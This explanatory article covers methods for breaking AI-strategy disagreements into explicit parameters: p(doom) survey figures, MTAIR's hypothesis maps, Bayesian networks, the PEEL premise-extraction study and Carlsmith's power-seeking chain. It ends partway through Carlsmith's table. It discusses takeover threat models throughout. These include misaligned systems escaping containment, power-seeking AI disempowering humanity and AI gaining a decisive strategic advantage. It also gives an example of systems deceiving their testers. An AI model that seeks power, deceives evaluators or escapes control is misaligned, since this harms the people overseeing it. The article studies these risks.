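# Structured models that break AI strategy disagreements into explicit parameters

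## What it means to break a strategic disagreement into parameters

AI strategy is the study of how governments, companies and researchers should act as artificial intelligence becomes more capable, including how fast to develop it, who should develop it, and how much risk of disaster to accept. Analysts reach opposed conclusions on these questions. Some have tried to make the conclusions comparable by rewriting each one as a small model, with a number for each separate assumption and a rule that combines the numbers. A *verdict* is an analyst's overall conclusion, such as a probability of catastrophe or a preferred strategy. A *decomposition* is a verdict rewritten as assumptions plus a rule, and a *parameter* is any quantity in the decomposition to which an analyst can give a value.

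### The present spread of estimates

Many published verdicts are probabilities that AI causes a catastrophe, known in the field as p(doom). In a 2023 survey for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely it is that progress in AI will lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Kauk (2026) reexamined the 1,321 answers in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. The answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% of them ranged from 0% to 70%. The mean is about three times the median because a minority of very high answers pulls it up.

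Kauk also put the question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement is weak evidence because, as Kauk notes, the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. If many systems learn from the same published polls, their agreement adds little information beyond those polls.

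The next round of the researcher survey collected answers in December 2024 and came out in September 2026. The median had risen to 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more.

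Other groups gave different estimates. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* (February 2026) found a median estimate of 25% among 59 respondents, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. An audience at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% to a nearly identical question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists likely reasons why this was higher than the researchers' 16.2%: a self-selected audience, different populations, an added word ("unimpeded") in the question, answers in bins, and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys. These reasons are sensible, but they don't show which belief about AI the audience and the researchers disagree on.

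Individual estimates are no easier to compare. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability of doom at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a founder of AMI Labs, thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gives 10–20% and says anyone who offers such a number is making a wild guess.

### Two analysts and three parameters

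*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes much of the variation to assumptions about how AI develops, how hard alignment is, and how institutions respond. A very simple decomposition has one parameter for each:

Risk = P(advanced AI arrives) × P(misaligned | arrives) × P(not contained | misaligned)

"Misaligned" means that the system pursues goals its developers did not intend, and "not contained" means that people fail to stop it before it causes a catastrophe. The vertical bar means "given that", so P(misaligned | arrives) is a *conditional probability*. It is the probability of misalignment when we consider only the futures in which advanced AI arrives.

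Suppose that analyst A puts the risk at 20% and analyst B at 0.45%. A's verdict is 44 times B's, and from the two verdicts alone neither can tell where to start arguing. Their parameters make it much clearer. (The figures are invented.)

| Parameter | A | B | A ÷ B | Logarithm of A ÷ B | Share of the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced AI arrives | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.89 | −0.051 | −3% |
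| Misaligned, given arrival | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 1.000 | 61% |
| Not contained, given misalignment | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.699 | 42% |
| Risk | 20% | 0.45% | 44.4 | 1.648 | 100% |

The last two columns use logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The ratios 0.89, 10 and 5 multiply to 44.4, so their logarithms (base 10 here, though any base gives the same shares) add up to the logarithm of 44.4. Each parameter's share is its logarithm divided by that total. Arrival has a negative share because B thinks arrival more likely than A does, which brings the two verdicts slightly closer together.

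A *crux* is a question whose answer would change someone's verdict. Misalignment is a crux here because adopting A's value for it would raise B's verdict from 0.45% to 4.5%. Arrival hardly matters to their disagreement, since A's value for it would only lower B's verdict to 0.40%.

Now add an analyst C, whose values are 0.25, 0.9 and 0.9. The product is again about 20%, even though A and C agree about very little. C doubts that advanced AI will arrive, but if it does, C's estimate of disaster rises to 81%, while A's rises only to 25%. With this problem in mind, Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* sorts real estimates by whether each person believes external control of AI can suffice, rather than by the number alone.

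Mixing conditional and unconditional figures causes the same problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, *conditional on* AI that can outperform humans on all tasks. That condition removes the arrival parameter. If "advanced AI" means the same thing in both places, C could hold the same beliefs and answer 81% to the conditional question and 20% to the one that Grace and colleagues asked.

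The gap divides exactly into 61, 42 and −3 only when the rule is a pure product. Suppose both analysts add a 5% chance of catastrophe from an independent route, such as deliberate misuse. The total chance of catastrophe is then 24% for A and 5.4% for B. The gap has shrunk from 44-fold to about 4-fold, although neither analyst has changed the original three parameters. Misalignment also no longer has a fixed share of the gap. Replacing B's value for misalignment with A's multiplies B's estimate by 1.7, while replacing A's value with B's divides A's estimate by 3.5. In the pure product, both factors were 10.

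### Point estimates and distributions

A's 0.5 for misalignment is a *point estimate*, a single number. It may summarize a *distribution*, a set of possible values with a weight on each. For example, A may think that alignment could turn out to be easy, in which case the chance of misalignment is 0.2, or hard, in which case it is 0.8, and be unable to tell which. Suppose A thinks the same way about containment, and the two questions are independent. With arrival fixed at 0.8, the four combinations are equally likely and give risks of 3.2%, 12.8%, 12.8% and 51.2%. The mean is still 20%, but on A's view there is now a one-in-four chance that the risk is above 50%.

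When each parameter can take any value in a range, instead of one of two values, analysts can't list every combination, so they use *Monte Carlo simulation*. A computer draws a random value for each parameter from its distribution, applies the rule, and records the result. It repeats this many thousands of times, and the recorded results form a distribution for the verdict.

The easiest mistake is to assume that the parameters are unrelated. Whatever makes alignment hard may also make containment hard. In that case, only two worlds are left, one at 3.2% and one at 51.2%, and the mean rises to 27.2%. The value of 0.5 for P(not contained | misaligned) would then be wrong, because a misaligned system would be evidence of being in the hard world. The correct value would be 0.68.

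One person's distribution is also different from a spread across people. The 0–70% range among AI researchers is a collection of point estimates, and it could be just as wide if every researcher were quite sure of their own number. Some studies do collect a distribution from each person. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts estimated how probable various severities of harm from each risk were over five years, under two scenarios. A single figure doesn't show how uncertain the person giving it is. Axios observes in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that inside a lab a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas almost nobody in ordinary life would accept that risk from a plane or a drug.

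### Four sources of disagreement

Analysts can differ over parameter values, the structure of the model, the definitions of its terms, and how good or bad the outcomes would be. Only disagreements about parameter values show up clearly in a table like the one for A and B.

Disagreement about a single premise can produce very different risk estimates. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and at 10% if progress by 2030 is rapid. Suppose two people accept both figures and, for simplicity, treat slow and rapid progress as the only possibilities. If one gives rapid progress a 20% chance and the other 80%, their overall risks are 3.6% and 8.4%. The evidence doesn't rule out either view. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International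 AI Safety Report*, consider it plausible that progress to 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically.

Doubt about which parameters and equations belong in a model, as opposed to what values they take, is *structural uncertainty*. It is harder to see than doubt about values because a missing parameter has no row in the table. One respondent in the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* expected most of the danger to come from downstream effects such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more effort to go into scenarios in which people use AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. An AI system that faithfully serves a dictator is not misaligned in the sense above, so the three-parameter product counts that outcome as safe. Government action can also be a missing parameter. A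 commenter under Hanania's essay suspects that some optimistic forecasters already assume governments will ban or curb the technology. If so, citing their low numbers as a reason not to regulate is circular, and a separate parameter for the government response would make this visible.

Definitions probably cause more confusion than they should, since they are the easiest of the four to fix. In September 2026 several figures of about 10% were in circulation at once. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) has one from Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, and NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* has another from a panel of more than 270 experts. Set beside two figures already mentioned, they describe four different events:

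| Whose figure | Event | Period | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hubinger, "greater than 10%" (Los Angeles Times) | Human extinction | Ten years | None |
| More than 270 experts (NDTV) | Over a million deaths, or over $100 billion in losses | Five years | No additional safeguards |
| Median expert (Forecasting Research Institute) | Over 10% of the people alive die within five years | To 2100 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 |
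| Median AI researcher, 2024 (Portfolio) | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No deadline | None |

At today's population, 10% of humanity is roughly 800 million people, so the death tolls in the second and third rows differ by a factor of about 800.

The same person can give two very different probabilities for what sounds like one question. In the discussion under the safety leaders' survey, a commenter put AI takeover within ten years at about 35% and mostly agreed with Ryan Greenblatt, another participant, who thinks literal extinction is about 25% likely given a takeover. Multiplying the two gives roughly 9% for a takeover in that period that ends in extinction. The commenter's probability of "doom" in that sense is 9%, but it is 35% if "doom" means any takeover within ten years. "Disempowerment" is also ambiguous. One respondent would not apply the term to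 a future in which human preferences, on reflection, still had a major influence, even if no humans of today's kind were around.

Estimates of when advanced AI will arrive also depend on how the question is worded. Portfolio reports that researchers in the 2024 round gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but put the 50% date for automating every occupation at 2098. The survey team does not know why the gap is so large. Anyone who fills in P(advanced AI arrives) therefore has to choose which of these two similar questions to answer.

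Finally, people may agree on every probability and still prefer different strategies because they value the outcomes differently. Suppose that going ahead with an AI project brings a gain G if all goes well and a loss L in a catastrophe, that the catastrophe has probability p, and that holding back brings neither gain nor loss. Going ahead is better when (1 − p) × G is larger than p × L, which means when p is below G / (G + L). That threshold is a *break-even value*, the value of a parameter at which two strategies are equally good. Someone who thinks a catastrophe would be four times as bad as success would be good has a threshold of 20%. For someone who thinks it would be 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. If both believe the risk is 10%, the first will favor going ahead and the second will favor holding back.

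People who assign different probabilities can also favor the same policy. A commenter under Hanania's essay argued that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same policy, which is right if the threshold lies well below 2%. In the 2024 survey, 34% of researchers would be most optimistic with faster development over the next five years, 29% with the current pace and 34% with a slower one. Those totals alone don't show how much of the split comes from different probabilities and how much from different values.

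### The devices that researchers have built

Researchers have developed several tools for breaking verdicts into parts. A *hypothesis map* is a diagram of claims with arrows showing which claims bear on which others; the MTAIR project (Modelling Transformative AI Risks) drew a large one. Another tool is a chain of conditional probabilities, longer than the one for A and B, which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used to assess the risk from power-seeking AI. Analysts can choose which questions to study by scoring cruxes on how much an answer would be expected to change one person's belief, or to narrow or widen the gap between two people. The Forecasting Research Institute has run forecasting tournaments and *adversarial collaborations*, joint studies in which people who disagree settle in advance what evidence would change their minds. Simulation models replace the single multiplication with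 many interacting quantities, and analysts usually check them with *sensitivity analysis*, which means varying a model's assumptions to see how much its output changes. Decision models also assign values to the outcomes, and analysts have used them to compare *concentration*, in which one leading project develops advanced AI, with *diffusion*, in which several projects of comparable strength do.

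## Maps of hypotheses and how they connect

Multiplying three parameters works when an argument is a single chain of steps, but arguments about AI usually branch. Whether future systems behave like agents with their own goals, for instance, affects both how fast they might improve and whether people could still correct their mistakes. Researchers draw hypothesis maps to keep track of such connections, usually before anyone assigns them numbers.

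### Cottier and Shah's diagram

In 2019 the researchers Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, a diagram of contested claims with a commentary. They use "alignment" to mean getting an AI system to reliably do what an overseer intends, or at least try to. The commentary covers 15 hypotheses, each phrased as a question. Arrows in the diagram connect these hypotheses to one another, to future scenarios and to research approaches.

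If a catastrophic AI failure would be overwhelmingly hard to recognize or anticipate, trial and error is too dangerous, and the sensible goal is something close to a proof that a system is safe. Otherwise, developers can plan to correct course as problems appear. Cottier and Shah think that how hard such a failure would be to recognize or anticipate depends significantly on whether the first AGI will act like a single agent pursuing a goal. (They define AGI, artificial general intelligence, as a system that at least matches any human at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks.) So two people may disagree about whether to fund proofs or experiments because one expects an agent and the other expects a collection of specialized services.

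Cottier and Shah also separated two claims that earlier writers had often treated as one. One box covers a sudden jump in capabilities on the way to AGI, most likely from a new algorithm, a new architecture or a large increase in resources. Another covers a jump after AGI, most likely from systems that improve themselves. A person can expect either jump without the other, so a survey question about "sudden progress" would mix two different beliefs.

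The diagram leaves out premises that seemed uncontroversial within the AI safety community, such as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. Readers outside that community may reject a premise that the diagram doesn't show. One commenter pointed out that it also leaves out non-technical issues: deliberate misuse, the chance that AI makes nuclear war more likely, and whether AI researchers will be careful by default. These omissions matter a lot for choosing a strategy.

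The arrows are quite informal and stand for "flows of evidence or soft relations". A reader asked why one of them ran from agent-like AI to a box about AI outcompeting humans economically. The reply, written some months after publication, was that the original reason was no longer certain, but it offered a plausible reconstruction. The same reply called another possible arrow too weak for the diagram's "clutter budget". A missing arrow may therefore only mean that the drawing had no room for it. Anyone who converts the drawing into a model that calculates probabilities has to check why each arrow is missing, because in such a model a missing arrow is a substantive assumption that one thing has no direct bearing on another.

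### The modules and arrows of MTAIR

The MTAIR project set out to make that conversion. It began with a year of funding from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, then continued with volunteers and grants. The team presented its map in a sequence of eight posts starting in August 2021, *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, and in a 2022 summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*.

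The team drew the maps in Analytica, a commercial program for drawing and running quantitative models. An oval or a plain rounded box is a *variable node*, which stands for a hypothesis, a crux or some other quantity. A box with a bold outline is a *module*, which opens into its own smaller map. Small squares stand for AND, OR and NOT. A name in italics marks an *alias*, a copy of a node placed elsewhere to make the diagram easier to read. Colors have no formal meaning.

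At the top level, most boxes are modules. Those on the left cover the inputs to AI progress: hardware, neuroscience, the requirements for building advanced AI, and a race to build it. They also include analogies, such as the one between AI development and human evolution. These modules feed into others about how and when people might build high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the project's term for AI advanced enough that it would likely transform society. Further modules cover how abruptly capabilities might rise and whether training might produce *mesa-optimizers*, learned systems that are themselves optimizers and whose goals may differ from the one their training rewarded. As an example of such a mismatch, Cottier and Shah point out that evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans also pursue pleasure when it doesn't lead to children.

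Safety research is along the top of the map. The team modeled two ways it could prevent misaligned HLMI. Developers could align the system before building it, or build one that lets people correct it as they go. The two outcomes are at the bottom right. In one, an HLMI or a coalition gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, enough power to dominate the rest of the world, and causes an existential catastrophe. The other, loss of control, includes a gradual slide toward catastrophe in which nobody gains such an advantage.

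An arrow from A to B means that learning about A should change your probability for B, whether or not A causes B. The module on analogies is the clearest case, since some people treat the history of human evolution as evidence about how quickly AI will progress, even though it won't affect that speed.

MTAIR's map is risky to use for choosing actions because only some of its arrows represent causes, and its notation doesn't show which. Suppose a model has an arrow from "today's systems deceive their testers" to "future systems are misaligned", and that the chance of misalignment is 60% with deception and 20% without it. A company that trains its systems to stop deceiving testers would not necessarily cut its risk from 60% to 20%, because the deception may be a symptom of a deeper problem that the training doesn't fix. To compare strategies, an analyst has to know which arrows are causal.

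### One path through the map

The MTAIR team gave an example of how disputes connect. Whether HLMI is agent-like affects whether it would try to modify itself or design its own successors. The feasibility of such self-improvement, which is debated separately, partly determines whether capabilities could rise very fast. A very fast rise could give the leading system, or whoever controls it, a decisive strategic advantage. The table uses invented figures to show how a belief at the start of this path affects the conclusion at the end.

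| Node | Probability if the node above is true | Probability if it is false | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The AI is agent-like | | | 60% |
| It modifies itself or designs successors | 40% | 15% | 30% |
| Capabilities rise very fast | 50% | 10% | 22% |
| Someone gains a decisive strategic advantage | 50% | 10% | 18.8% |
| Existential catastrophe | 40% | 5% | 11.6% |

Each overall figure is an average of the two probabilities in its row, weighted by how likely the node above is. For self-improvement, this is 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 15% = 30%. The 5% in the last row covers a gradual loss of control.

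Suppose one analyst is certain that the AI will be agent-like and another is certain that it won't. If they accept everything else in the table, the first arrives at a 12.1% risk of catastrophe and the second at 10.7%. Their estimates differ by only 1.4 percentage points because each arrow passes on only part of the difference. Agency changes the chance of self-improvement by 25 percentage points, self-improvement changes the chance of a fast rise by 40, and the next two steps have effects of 40 and 35. The overall effect is 0.25 × 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.014.

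That seems far too small, given that Cottier and Shah call agency "a strong crux". But they had more than one path in mind. An agent-like system might also be more dangerous once it has an advantage, because it would use that advantage for its own ends. To represent this, we can add an arrow straight from agency to catastrophe and set the chance of catastrophe after a decisive advantage at 60% if the AI is agent-like and 10% if it isn't. With the other figures unchanged, the analyst who is certain of agency now gets 16.2%, and the one who is certain of the opposite gets 5.8%.

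The gap between them has grown from 1.4 points to 10.4, while the risk for someone who puts agency at 60% has barely changed, from 11.6% to 12.1%. Someone who checked only whether the final number looked reasonable would barely notice the change. But that one arrow determines whether agency is a minor detail or one of the main things to argue about. Two people using different maps can easily reach the same conclusion but disagree about which research would change it.

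### The second phase, and how much of it happened

The map was supposed to be the first of two phases. In the second, the team planned to add probabilities collected from experts to the model, and users could replace any of these with their own. Monte Carlo simulation would then produce a distribution for outcomes such as the arrival of transformative AI by a given date. A decision maker could use the results to examine, for example, how the value of investing in an alignment strategy would change if hardware improved faster than expected.

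The last post in the sequence, *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, explains why the team started with *pile sorting*, a method from sociology and anthropology, instead of asking for numbers first. A date for HLMI is of little use if experts mean different things by the term, or if some of them think the term makes no sense. In pile sorting, an expert gets a set of cards with terms from AI safety, groups them in whatever way seems useful, and explains the groups aloud. The expert can add cards or put the same card in several groups. Comparing the results might reveal that two experts divide up the subject differently, before either has given a probability. The team had not found a way to summarize the results other than long discussion.

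The post also proposes *meta-uncertainties*, which are doubts about the whole exercise, such as how reliable long-term forecasts are and whether the model has the right structure. A user who thinks long-term forecasting is very unreliable could give the model's conclusions less weight. This is reasonable, but the model can't determine what that weight should be.

Combining the experts' opinions would also have caused trouble. The post mentions averaging them node by node as an option for domains where the structure is undisputed. If catastrophe requires two independent conditions, and one expert gives them 90% and 10% while the other gives them 10% and 90%, both experts put the risk at 9%. Averaging their answers for each condition gives 50% and 50%, so the model's estimate of the risk is 25%, almost three times what either expert believes. Running the model separately for each expert and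 then averaging the results gives 9%. MTAIR's plan allowed for calculations based on a subset of experts or on a weighted average, and the choice between them could matter as much as the experts' answers.

Most of this phase seems not to have happened. When the team published the last post, it had tested its elicitation methods internally but had not used them with outside experts. Aryeh Englander, who co-led the project, wrote in a comment under the third post that the team had built a dashboard where people could enter their own numbers and get updated results, but had not yet done much of the quantitative part or begun formal elicitation. The 2022 report describes an initial implementation that can incorporate probability estimates, which does not mean the team had collected any.

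In 2023 members of the project released a working Analytica model with about 150 objects and described it in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*. Users can move sliders and watch the probability of catastrophe change. However, the model relies on Carlsmith's chain of conditional probabilities for its detailed account of how a catastrophe could happen, and its expert numbers come from reviewers of his report. Apparently no one ever added numbers to the much larger 2021 map. The 2023 model exceeds the 101-object limit of Analytica's free edition, but people can still load and run it there or use it in a browser.

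The gap that MTAIR tried to fill remains. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, finds that most analysis of catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative, and that analysts usually express uncertainty and disagreement through narratives and multiple scenarios instead of explicit probabilities.

### Why numbers are hard to add

The number of probabilities that a node needs grows very quickly with the number of arrows pointing to it. In the table above, self-improvement has a single parent, agency, and needs two probabilities. Those two figures already average over the separate question of whether self-improvement is feasible. If feasibility gets a node of its own, there are four combinations to consider:

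| | Self-improvement is feasible | It is not feasible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI is agent-like | 80% | 0% |
| The AI is not agent-like | 30% | 0% |

(If feasibility has a probability of 50% and is independent of agency, these figures average out to the earlier 40% and 15%.)

A yes/no node with *k* yes/no parents needs 2^*k* conditional probabilities, one for each combination of the parents' values. Five parents require 32 and ten require 1,024. Five parents with three possible values each, such as slow, medium and fast, require 243. Each expert has to supply these numbers separately, so twenty experts would have to supply 640 to fill in a single node with five yes/no parents.

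Most of the 32 questions would also be very strange. An expert might have to estimate the chance of catastrophe given that the AI is not agent-like, improves itself, gains capability slowly, still gives someone a decisive advantage, and faces no government regulation. People have little experience with such combinations, so their answers would probably be close to guesses. According to the elicitation post, the experts whose answers would be most useful are also often the people whose time is most valuable.

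Leaving out arrows is the main way to reduce the number of probabilities an analyst needs. Five yes/no variables with no assumptions about how they relate require 31 probabilities, one for each of the 32 possible combinations except the last, which follows because they must add up to 100%. The five-node path needs only nine, one for agency and two for each of the other nodes. Adding the direct arrow from agency to catastrophe raises the number to 11. The reduction comes entirely from assuming that the missing arrows don't matter.

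Another shortcut is to restrict how the parents combine. In a *noisy-OR* rule, a standard device in this kind of modeling, each parent has its own chance of bringing about the outcome, independently of the others. Five parents then need five numbers instead of 32. But many arguments about AI risk depend on things happening together. Suppose misalignment alone has a 2% chance of leading to catastrophe, a decisive advantage alone also has a 2% chance, and the two together have a 50% chance. For the combination, which is the case most people worry about, a noisy-OR rule that uses the two single figures gives a probability of 1 − 0.98 × 0.98, or about 4%, instead of 50%.

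### What a map without loops leaves out

MTAIR's map is a *directed acyclic graph*, which means that you can never follow the arrows from a node and come back to it. This makes it possible to treat the map as a *Bayesian network*, a model that calculates the probability of any complete scenario by multiplying one probability for each node:

P(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × P(X₂ | parents of X₂) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

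This rule doesn't work when the map contains a loop. For example, two AI companies might each have a 90% chance of cutting corners on safety if the other does and a 10% chance if the other doesn't, so there is an arrow in each direction. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.81 for both cutting corners, 0.81 for neither doing so, and 0.01 for each of the two cases where only one does. These add up to 1.64, so they can't be the probabilities of the four scenarios.

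The usual fix is to give each company a separate node for every year, with arrows that run only from one year to the next. Suppose neither company cuts corners at first, and each reacts to what its rival did the year before. The chance that a given company cuts corners is then 10% in the first year, 18% in the second, 34% in the fifth and 45% in the tenth. The calculation now works, but it needs 20 nodes for two companies and one kind of decision.

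MTAIR's top-level map includes a race to HLMI as an input. An analyst can set the intensity of the race and see how it affects the rest of the map. But the race also responds to things the map puts downstream of it. A near-disaster might lead governments to intervene, or news of rapid progress in one country might lead another to spend more. The analyst has to work out the result of all these reactions in their head and enter it as a single value. This is a serious weakness for questions about AI strategy, because the reactions of governments and companies are often what the analyst wants to predict.

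### Networks extracted from written arguments

MTAIR's team built its map by hand, mostly from the literature, its own understanding and conversations with researchers. AMTAIR, a later thesis project, aims to automate that work with language models. It is meant to turn a written argument into an indented list of claims, with the factors that influence each claim beneath it, and then turn the list into a Bayesian network with probabilities. The project's *Preface* cites MTAIR's manual approach as an inspiration and a benchmark.

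Automatic extraction could save months of work and let analysts compare many authors in the same format, but it also introduces errors that a reader may not notice. The chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations* lists six probabilities for Carlsmith's premises and gives the result as 5%, but the six numbers multiply to 6.4%. Either a premise or the total is wrong, and a network built from that list would carry the mistake into every later calculation. Multiplying the extracted numbers and comparing the result with the author's own total is an easy check that any automatic method should include.

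The chapter also treats arrows as causal beliefs, whereas MTAIR's arrows only had to be informative. Causal arrows are useful for comparing policies, but they are harder to extract because people use the same words for causes and for evidence. For example, "AI will be dangerous because companies are racing" gives a cause of the danger, while the worry in "AI will be dangerous because the experts are worried" is only evidence of it. A language model has to distinguish the two when it extracts arrows. The chapter names feedback loops as one way AI governance differs from ordinary policy, but its Bayesian networks are acyclic, so they too need separate copies of the variables for each year to represent those loops.

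### PEEL and the roots of disagreement

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, use language models to find where two people's arguments diverge, not to estimate the risk from AI. They applied their method, PEEL (Premise Extraction using an Ensemble of LLMs), to nearly all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews. The episodes were released between April 2018 and March 2026 and yielded 1,943 conclusions about AI and its risks.

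At each stage, two language models do the same task separately, and a third compares their outputs and makes the final decision. The models first summarize what a guest said about AI. They then identify the guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, and sort the premises into five types. For each topic, they pair every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker and check whether the same person could hold both. If not, they look for the premises that conflict. A conflict is a *root* if it doesn't depend on any other, and *derivative* if it would disappear once the speakers settled a root.

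The models classified 82% of the 9,182 pairs on existential risk as real disagreements. The table shows what the root conflicts were about. The third column gives the share each type would have if conflicts followed the mix of premises in the two arguments.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Expected share | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causal: one thing leads to another | 40.1% | 28.6% | Good AI systems can be a defense against rogue ones (LeCun) |
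| Forecast: what will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% | Superintelligence will emerge gradually (LeCun) |
| Factual: what is or was the case | 19.0% | 38.6% | Formal verification never reaches 100% certainty (Yampolskiy) |
| Evaluative: what is good or bad | 11.1% | 16.6% | Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof (Andreessen) |
| Definitional: what something means | About 4% | About 5.5% | Controlling superintelligence forever is like a perpetual safety machine (Yampolskiy) |

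(The definitional figures are what remains after subtracting the other four.)

Facts made up well over a third of what the speakers said but less than a fifth of the roots of disagreement. Most of the conflict was over forecasts and causes. The pattern varied by topic. Forecasts alone accounted for 47.8% of the roots in the debate about AI and employment. Values played a larger part in the one about AI and human relationships, although the sample was too small to be sure.

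The 40.1% is the most important figure for anyone building a hypothesis map. Disagreements over facts and forecasts are mostly about how likely a node is, and people can express them by entering different numbers into the same map. A causal disagreement is about how strong an arrow is, or whether it exists. As the agency example showed, changing one arrow can change which questions matter. If Koçak and colleagues are right, a map that fixes the arrows and asks experts only about the nodes would miss the largest source of disagreement.

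Their comparison of Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy shows what the method produces for two people with extreme and opposite verdicts. PEEL found seven conflicts, three of them roots:

- Will capabilities arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up? (forecast)
- Can many good AI systems make the failure of a rogue one recoverable? (causal)
- Does the historical pattern, in which people find countermeasures to each new technology, apply to a risk that allows no second chance? (factual)

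The other four conflicts all derive from the forecast. They include disagreements over whether developers can reliably build obedience into a system and whether making AI better also makes it safer. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable, so values don't explain their disagreement.

This is a much better agenda for a debate than comparing 99.99% with "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", but the details are less convincing. In the forecast conflict, LeCun claims that superintelligence will emerge gradually, and Yampolskiy claims that AI systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves. Both could easily be true. The causal and factual conflicts both rest on Yampolskiy's premise that existential risks allow no second chance. If LeCun fully accepted that premise, both might disappear, so they are probably not independent. LeCun concludes that the risks are manageable,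 and Yampolskiy that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. Even these conclusions may be compatible, because people manage plenty of risks without a guarantee.

One root of the disagreement between the investor Marc Andreessen and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky is whether arguments for existential risk are testable. This is a disagreement about what should count as evidence, though PEEL labels it factual. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their five types don't separate disagreements about the world from disagreements about the grounds for belief. Someone like Andreessen might reject a whole hypothesis map before giving a value for any node.

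To check the extraction, two doctoral students worked through the summaries of thirty speakers on their own and then reviewed PEEL's version. Both accepted 196 of its 200 chains of reasoning without reservation, had minor reservations about the other four, and found nothing that the models had made up. This is a good result, but the students had seen the same thirty summaries when they assessed an earlier version in November 2025, so a new sample would have been a harder test. More importantly, they checked whether PEEL had extracted the arguments correctly from the summaries, while the percentages in the table also depend on later judgments about which premises conflict and which conflicts are roots. The reported check on those judgments is how often the language models agreed with one another.

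Unstated premises are another difficulty. About three quarters of the conclusions rest on an argument with at least one premise that the speaker never expressed, and the models fill these in by assuming that the speaker meant to be coherent. Evaluative premises are the most often unstated, at 42.5%. Often more than one premise would fit. If a guest argues that we should stop building AI because it could cause extinction, the missing premise could be that no risk of extinction is acceptable, or that this risk is too large for the benefits. Only someone with the second view might go ahead if the risk fell to 1%. An interviewer could ask which premise the guest meant, but the transcript alone isn't enough to tell. If the models tend to fill the gap with something most people would accept, they will find too few disagreements about values.

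Koçak and colleagues reply that unstated values do enter their analysis, and that they did find value conflicts in the debate about relationships. They also point out that the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a study whose 22 participants could question each other for months, has similar findings about where the disagreement lies. The agreement between two such different methods is probably the best evidence that the overall pattern is real, even if some individual classifications are wrong.

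PEEL also doesn't show how much each root matters. The dispute over gradual progress could explain nearly all of the disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy, or very little. Finding out would require each of them to estimate how likely gradual progress is, and how likely a catastrophe would be with and without it.

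## Chains of conditional probabilities

Unlike a list of conflicting premises, a chain of conditional probabilities shows how much each conflict contributes to the difference between two people's verdicts, because every step has a number and the verdict is the product of those numbers. Carlsmith set out the best-known chain about AI risk in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), while working at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He divided the case for worry into six premises and gave each a probability.

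### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls APS systems. They have *advanced* capabilities, outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They *plan* in pursuit of objectives. They are also *strategically aware*, so their models of the world are accurate enough to represent what they could gain from power over people. Power is useful for almost any objective, so a system whose objectives are slightly wrong may have a reason to seek it. Carlsmith contrasts such a system with a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but doesn't work against the people cleaning it up.

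Each probability in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true, and the deadline is 2070.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
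| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
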